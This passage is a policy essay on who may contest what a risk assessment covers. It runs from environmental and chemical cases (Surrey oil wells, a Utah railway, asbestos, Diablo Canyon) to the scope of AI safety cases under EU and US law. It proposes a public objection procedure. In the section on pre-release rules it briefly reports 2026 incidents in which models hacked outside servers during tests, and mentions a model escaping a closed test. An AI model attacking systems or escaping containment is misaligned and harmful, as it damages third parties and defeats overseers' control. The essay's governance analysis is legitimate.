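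The facts explain some of the difference between the British and American decisions. The Surrey wells would produce oil themselves, whereas the railway would carry oil that other companies had yet to drill. But the British majority asked how certain and measurable an effect was, and a court applying that test to the railway would at least want to know how much oil it would lead companies to extract. The American majority held that a separate project breaks the chain of causation, even if an agency could foresee the drilling.

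*A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (Legal Planet, 2025) objects that ordinary liability law does not work this way. A landlord who refuses to mend a tenant's lock may be liable for a later burglary, even though the burglar made a separate decision. The article also notes an exception in the opinion, under which closely related projects may count as one. Without such a rule, an agency could split a motorway into short stretches and assess each alone. Courts will therefore still have to decide where one project ends, although they must now give more weight to the agency's answer.

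The two courts also seem to disagree about what an assessment is for. Sotomayor argued, roughly, that it exists to help an official decide, so there is little point in studying a harm the official has no power to act on. Lord Sales, dissenting in London, similarly thought that central government should deal with emissions from burning oil, because a county council was the wrong body to make climate policy. The British majority saw a second purpose, which was to tell the public the likely consequences whatever the council decided. Voters can object to a national policy even if their council can't change it. As with the landlord's heater, whether the boundary is adequate depends on the purpose, which here the judges had to work out from the law.

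Finch's victory made the council's permission for the oil project unlawful. The council had to decide again, taking the missing emissions into account, but it could still approve the project. In January 2025, a Scottish court followed the ruling and found the consents for two North Sea fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, unlawful for the same omission, while leaving the developers free to apply again. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that *Seven County* would have narrowed the US review of the Keystone XL oil pipeline had the court decided the case ten years earlier.

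### Asbestos that is already in the wall

In chemical regulation, a risk assessment's scope was widened mainly because of the wording of a law. The Toxic Substances Control Act makes the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evaluate certain chemicals under their "conditions of use", which it defines as the circumstances in which a chemical is intended, known or reasonably foreseen to be made, processed, distributed, used or disposed of. In 2017 the agency announced that it would ignore uses for which nobody still made the chemical. Hardly anyone still puts asbestos in new insulation, so the agency proposed to leave out the asbestos already inside buildings.

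Under the act, any person may ask a court to review such a rule within 60 days, but they must also show that it harms them. One challenger was a union whose members encounter asbestos when they demolish or repair buildings, and the agency conceded that this was enough to show harm.

In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Safer Chem Healthy Families v. Usepa* that most of the exclusion was unlawful. The judges reasoned that "used" and "disposed of" have their own meanings in the definition. If water still runs through lead pipes, people are using lead, even if no factory makes such pipes. Tearing out old insulation next year will be a disposal. But the judges let the agency ignore asbestos that was already buried, because they read the definition as covering only present and future acts.

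A family drinking from a well beside an old dump may be in more danger than one with asbestos safely sealed in the attic. The court could not weigh that because its job was to decide what Congress had written. An objector who goes to court therefore has to show that the assessor's boundary contradicts the wording of a law. Ulrich's villager could question the planner without citing a law, but the planner could ignore the question.

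The challengers also lost on a point where timing mattered. The agency must publish, early in each evaluation, the uses it expects to consider. For 1,4-dioxane, a solvent that also turns up as a contaminant, it said it would leave out cases where factories make the chemical as a by-product. The judges would not rule on this omission because the lawsuit was about the general rule. The agency pointed out that the challengers could contest the final evaluation, but it has three years or more to finish one, so people may have to wait years after learning of an omission before they can force the agency to correct it.

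Even after the court victory, opponents complained that the agency's asbestos assessment of December 2020 left out past uses and all but one type of fibre, Courthouse News reported. In September 2025, the agency proposed rules that would give it more discretion over which uses to include.

### Would a terrorist attack be an effect of a licence?

American appeals courts had already disagreed about how far to follow a chain of causes. Mothers for Peace, a Californian citizens' group, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the possibility of a terrorist attack on a planned spent-fuel store at the Diablo Canyon power station. The commission argued that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision, that nobody could calculate its probability, that NEPA did not require a worst-case study, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

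The Ninth Circuit rejected all four arguments in 2006. The commission had called attacks on nuclear sites too speculative to assess, which was difficult to reconcile with how hard it was working to protect the sites from attack. The judges accepted that the commission might have to keep some details secret, but ruled that this did not excuse it from doing the study.

In 2009 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, took the opposite view. When the Oyster Creek plant applied to run for twenty more years, New Jersey asked for the review to cover an attack by aircraft. The judges thought the renewal was not a close enough cause of such an attack, partly because the commission has no control over the airspace. They added that the commission had already studied sabotage at nuclear plants in general. The commission continued to consider terrorism in environmental reviews only in the western states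 covered by the 2006 ruling, so the scope of a review depended on where the plant was.

The commission did the extra assessment that Mothers for Peace had won, but the group could not check its scope because the commission withheld the details of the attacks it had considered. The group asked for a closed hearing to examine those details. The commission refused, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal.

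### Putting analysts and residents on the same study

Lawsuits come late and set people against each other. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended a less adversarial method, the "analytic-deliberative process". Interested and affected people help to frame the question before the analysts begin. The analysts report back, and the group discusses the findings and may ask for a different analysis. The council wanted analysts to do "the right science" as well as do it correctly, since a flawless study of cancer won't help residents who are mainly worried about asthma. It thought routine decisions needed much less of this.

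After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, the oil industry agreed to pay for a citizens' council in Prince William Sound, Alaska, under a contract meant to protect the council's independence. Busenberg described in *Collaborative and adversarial analysis in environmental policy* (1999) how the council and the industry first argued about escort tugs for oil tankers using separate studies, and neither side trusted the other's. The council, the industry and government agencies then sponsored and supervised a single risk assessment together. Both sides accepted much of what it found, and the industry stationed a rescue tug at the entrance to the sound.

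However, the method has no legal force. An agency can invite people, listen to them and change nothing, and it usually picks whom to invite. The Alaskan council was in a stronger position than most invited residents because it had its own money and staff, and Congress had written a role for such councils into law.

### What did the objections cost, and what did they change?

| Dispute | How long it took | What followed |
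|---|---|---|
| Mackenzie Valley pipeline | Inquiry from 1974 to 1977 | The government rejected the route |
| Diablo Canyon fuel store | Licence in 2004, ruling in 2006 | The new assessment found no significant effect, and the store opened |
| Past uses of chemicals | Rule in 2017, ruling in 2019 | In 2024 the EPA found that asbestos already in buildings poses an unreasonable risk |
| Horse Hill oil wells | Permission in 2019, ruling in 2024 | The council had to reconsider, counting the burning of the oil |
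| Utah railway | Approval in 2021, ruling in 2025 | The original assessment stood |

Asbestos is the clearest case of a wider scope changing a finding, and the change came seven years after the rule. At Diablo Canyon, the wider scope apparently changed only the paperwork. The study wasn't necessarily pointless, since nobody could have known the answer beforehand, but it is a fair example of what critics complain about.

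The Utah railway is a better example. More than three years after the board approved it, construction had not begun, and the objectors turned out to have no case. Dobkin (2025) argues that lawsuits have steadily widened environmental reviews, and asks whether a law about disclosure has become a means of blocking projects. An agency that fears a lawsuit has a strong reason to study anything a judge might ask about, which helps explain why the railway's review ran to 3,600 pages. Opponents can also gain from a lawsuit they lose, because it delays the project. Suppose a wind farm would prevent 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and a lawsuit about the view holds it up for three years before failing. The delay adds 600,000 tonnes of emissions, none of which appear in the assessment.

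Some of the evidence for this complaint is weaker than it looks. In Bloomberg Law, lawyers who have represented mining interests blame NEPA for a 17-year delay at the Kensington gold mine in Alaska. But the mine's best-known lawsuit, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009, was about a Clean Water Act permit to put waste in a lake. A narrower environmental review would not have prevented that lawsuit. The courts also don't always side with objectors. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* counts eighteen NEPA cases in the Supreme Court, and environmental plaintiffs lost all of them.

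Powerful groups can also use these procedures. More than a dozen trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council, joined the EPA's side in the asbestos case. They could afford to follow the agency's work for years, which a person living with old asbestos insulation could not. Berger's funding reduced this imbalance for one inquiry. The £5,000 limit in England helps claimants who lose, but it does not cover the cost of hiring experts such as toxicologists.

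A government can speed up decisions without narrowing what an assessment covers, by setting an early deadline for objections or limiting what a court may do about a valid one. The United States did both in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permits in decades. Unions and the clean energy industry supported it, and environmental and tribal groups opposed it. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) sets out the new rules. Objectors have 150 days to sue over an environmental review, and only those who commented during the public comment period may do so. If they win, the court can send the review back for correction but can no longer cancel the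 project's approval.

The deadline may be the smallest obstacle for objectors. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo criticizing the bill as it stood in October, Bookbinder (2026) concedes that 150 days is plenty for anyone who has followed the review. The rule about comments is harder on people who haven't, such as a family that learns about the railway when the surveyors arrive. The limit on remedies affects even the best-prepared objector. If a court finds that an agency left out flooding, the agency must write the missing chapter, but the company can keep laying track in the meantime.

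## Who should contest the boundary of an AI safety case?

An American who objects to a railway's environmental review can comment during a set period and challenge the review in court by a deadline, but someone who thinks an AI company's safety argument leaves out an important harm has no comparable procedure.

For example, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define tiers of danger for four named risks, including harmful manipulation, according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They may use other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI has signed the Code, but its Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation, only for the other three risks.

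A voter worried about elections could discover this by reading two public documents. The Code lets companies publish only a summary, so the regulator may already have seen tiers that the public hasn't. OpenAI may have a good answer, but the voter needs somebody who can ask for it.

A useful challenger needs access to the company's evidence, the technical competence to judge it, independence from the company, and the power to compel an answer. Each candidate is weak on at least one of these.

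| Candidate | Access to information | Technical competence | Independence | Power to compel an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own reviewers | Very good | High | Low | Some can veto a training run |
| Whistleblowers | Good on their own work | High | They risk their jobs | Only through a regulator, a court or publicity |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | High in their own field | Partial, as the developer chooses them | Little |
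| State institutes | Often by agreement | High | Fairly good | Usually none |
| Regulators | They can demand it | Depends on hiring | Good | Strong, within the law's scope |
| Courts | Good once a case begins | They rely on experts | High | Strong, but late |
| Deployers | How the model behaves in their service | High on its use, lower on the model | They depend on the supplier | Contracts, and a complaint in the EU |
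| Affected people | Published summaries | They know the harm better than the model | High | Almost none |

### People inside the company

OpenAI's reviewers could probably answer the voter's question in an afternoon. Under the company's September 2026 guidelines, one of them has to write a dissent before a major training run continues, but the dissent helps the voter only if somebody publishes it.

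Staff also know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as whether the reason for an exclusion came before or after a bad test result. The Code gives them limited protection, because it lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as one example of a healthy risk culture, not as a separate commitment. The experts who chaired the drafting thought existing legal protections were inadequate and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has since opened an anonymous one, described in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

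Whistleblowers are less useful when nobody in the company has thought of the harm. An engineer can report that a manager hid a test result, but not that the company should have consulted people the engineer has never met.

### Evaluators and state institutes

Under the Code, independent outsiders must evaluate a model for each systemic risk unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call lasting 20 business days counts as a search. "Independent" means not financially, operationally or managerially dependent on the company, which might disqualify an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer.

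After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rights are valuable, but they apply to risks the company has already identified. An evaluator could report that a manipulation test was poor even if no one had asked whether another harm belonged on the company's list of risks.

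The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is weaker. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). A company that considered a harm irrelevant could also consider outside testing for it inappropriate.

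State institutes are more independent. The Code's chairs praised Britain's AI Security Institute for hiring leading researchers from the AI companies, but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. It can therefore tell a company that something is missing from a safety case, but can't require the company to add it.

### What the European regulator can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had much stronger powers. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand a company's documents, and the company risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself, ask for source code and appoint independent experts. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of global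 turnover or €15 million.

Lawyers disagree about how much the word "request" weakens these powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot remove a model from the European market and can at most impose fines. But a company that refuses a request under Article 93 risks a fine, so it can't treat the request as optional.

Staffing may be a greater limitation. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Code's chairs had wanted an AI safety unit of 100.

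The AI Office can ask OpenAI about its manipulation tiers, but the voter has no right to make it do so. Individuals can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but not to complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that a business that builds a service on the model can complain about breaches of those duties. Everyone else has to hope that the AI Office acts on its own initiative, or persuade a national authority to request an investigation.

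Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, distinguish between what a rule lets the state see and what it lets an affected person challenge. They read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but specifies that this creates no enforceable right. Europe's rules for AI models have a similar gap, since the AI Office can examine a great deal but a voter can't require it to do so.

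### Which harms must a European safety assessment cover?

The Code's four named risks match the four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but companies must also look for others. They start with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they have to consider include discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power. They then ask whether each risk is specific to the most advanced models, would significantly affect the European market, and could spread at scale.

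People fought over this arrangement during the drafting. Earlier drafts named large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They had a strong textual argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, as Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* shows. Supporters of the change could argue that discrimination doesn't require an advanced model and that other laws already address it.

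The final text is a compromise. A company has to consider fundamental rights, but it decides first whether any particular risk to them is systemic. In the earlier example of a benefits office whose software wrongly flags honest claimants, the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models because much simpler software makes the same mistake. That may be a reason to regulate the benefits office instead, but the claimants can't use the complaints tool to challenge the developer's reasoning.

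The developer also does not have to talk to claimants. The Code lists eight kinds of method for gathering information, including lay interviews, community consultations, web searches and literature reviews, and a developer could choose only the searches.

### Do the rules apply before release?

If a model attacks a website owner's server during a test, the owner may have a harder case than the voter. The AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or enters service (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the hacking incidents of summer 2026 because they happened during tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori gave a related reason in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), which is that the Act is product legislation,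 designed around when a product enters the market or comes into use.

One reply is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though MLex notes that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. Another is that the Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Commission also told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a large pre-training run until the model is retired.

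Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, tries to reconcile the provisions. In his reading, the Act excludes activity before any deployment but covers a model that a company uses internally, unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. The Act would therefore probably apply to a model that handles a company's legal work, but not to the same model during an initial hacking test.

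Pistillo also separates this from the duties that apply to a model the Act does cover, which extend back to its development. A company that sells a model in Europe may therefore have to account for how it tested that model, while a company that decides its model is too dangerous to sell might not. If this is correct, the law could be weakest for the models that most need supervision.

The first cases may settle some of this. In October, the AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as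 a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's only official comment was that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

### What American law adds

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is clearer about timing. As Pistillo points out, it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. But it covers a narrow range of harms. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is much like the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so hacking a statistics website would rarely qualify. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under these rules. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

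The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can look at harms of any size. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). If a company advertised a model as safe for children after testing it only on adults, the agency could call the claim deceptive. The company might respond by testing the model on children's questions, but it might also just stop making the claim, so rules against deception are better at making companies disclose where they drew the boundary than at making them widen it.

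American courts could go further if a law specified what a developer had to assess, as one did in the asbestos case.

### Has public participation changed a developer's scope?

AI companies have sometimes changed a model after asking the public how it should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, describes how about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on those rules, and it showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec and changed parts of it in response.

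No one in either exercise was asked which harms a safety case should cover. Citizens' assemblies have mostly advised governments, not companies. In Belgium, for example, 60 randomly selected residents discussed AI over three weekends in 2024 and gave their recommendations to European leaders.

There is no well-documented case of public participation changing the scope of a developer's safety assessment. But companies have hardly tried it, so this doesn't show that participation can't work. Gaikwad and colleagues note that most efforts to involve the public in AI stop at informing or consulting people. The citizens' council in Alaska got further with the oil industry, but few members of the public have its resources.

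### Experts, the public and secrecy

The case for letting experts set the scope is strongest for rare catastrophes. Few people know which laboratory step prevents a novice from making a dangerous virus, and survey respondents might overlook it in favour of more familiar harms. People who would die in a future epidemic can't organise as an affected group today. Publishing a detailed list of threats could also help an attacker, and a long consultation could delay the release of a model that finds software flaws before criminals do.

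The case for public involvement is strongest when some people gain at others' expense. A statistician can calculate how often the benefits software flags honest claimants, but the claimants know what happens when a payment stops for three weeks. Experts may also share a company's interests, or just its habits of thought.

However, it makes more sense to divide the questions about each harm between experts and the public than to divide the harms themselves. Experts should have more say about whether a harm could happen and how likely it is, while the public should have more say about whose losses matter and how much risk they will tolerate. OpenAI's choice between a threshold of thousands of deaths and one of 50 concerns a catastrophe, but biological knowledge isn't enough to make that choice. Discrimination also raises technical questions about samples and error rates.

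The scope of a safety case also needs less secrecy than its test results do. A company can say that it assessed biological weapons without naming the viruses. It can also say that it left out election interference, and this would not help anybody to interfere. Some disputes will still depend on confidential details, as the one over the Diablo Canyon fuel store did. A representative with security clearance could check those details for the public, but the public would have to take their word for it.

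### One way to object

The AI Act already provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel makes a well-supported request, the Commission may demand information from a company, and an alert from the panel can lead to an evaluation of the model. The public has no formal way to make the panel consider an objection. A modest procedure could provide one:

1. When its main training run begins, the company publishes a short scope statement. It lists the harms, people, uses and stages of development that the safety case will cover. For each known exclusion, it gives a reason and names whoever has accepted responsibility for the harm.
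2. For 20 business days, anyone may object. They must explain whom the omission affects and how including it might change a decision, but don't have to prove that it has already harmed them.
3. A publicly funded advocate helps people without lawyers, and raises objections for people who don't know about the model.
4. The scientific panel, joined by randomly selected members of the public, groups similar objections and sends the serious ones to the company.
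5. The company has ten business days to widen the scope or explain in writing why it won't. If the panel finds the answer inadequate, it asks the Commission to use its legal powers.

Steps 2 and 5 would take about six weeks if the panel sorted objections as they arrived. A large training run often lasts longer than that, so the procedure need not delay a release. A serious incident would reopen the statement.

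The voter could use this procedure to ask about the manipulation tiers, and OpenAI could settle the question by citing a document it had already given the AI Office. A website owner would probably not know that a test was about to begin, but the advocate could ask what protected the servers a model might reach.

This arrangement has weak points. The Commission's powers mainly concern systemic risks, so the benefits claimants might still have no remedy. If the research exemption covers testing, the company would not have to answer the advocate's question. Objectors could use AI to write thousands of plausible submissions, and the panel would have few staff to help it decide which deserved an answer. The advocate would face a similar choice about whom to represent.

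A company could also accept every objection, add the harms to its list, and test for them badly. The safety case would then be wider, but the voter would still need a competent evaluator to find out whether the manipulation test was any good.
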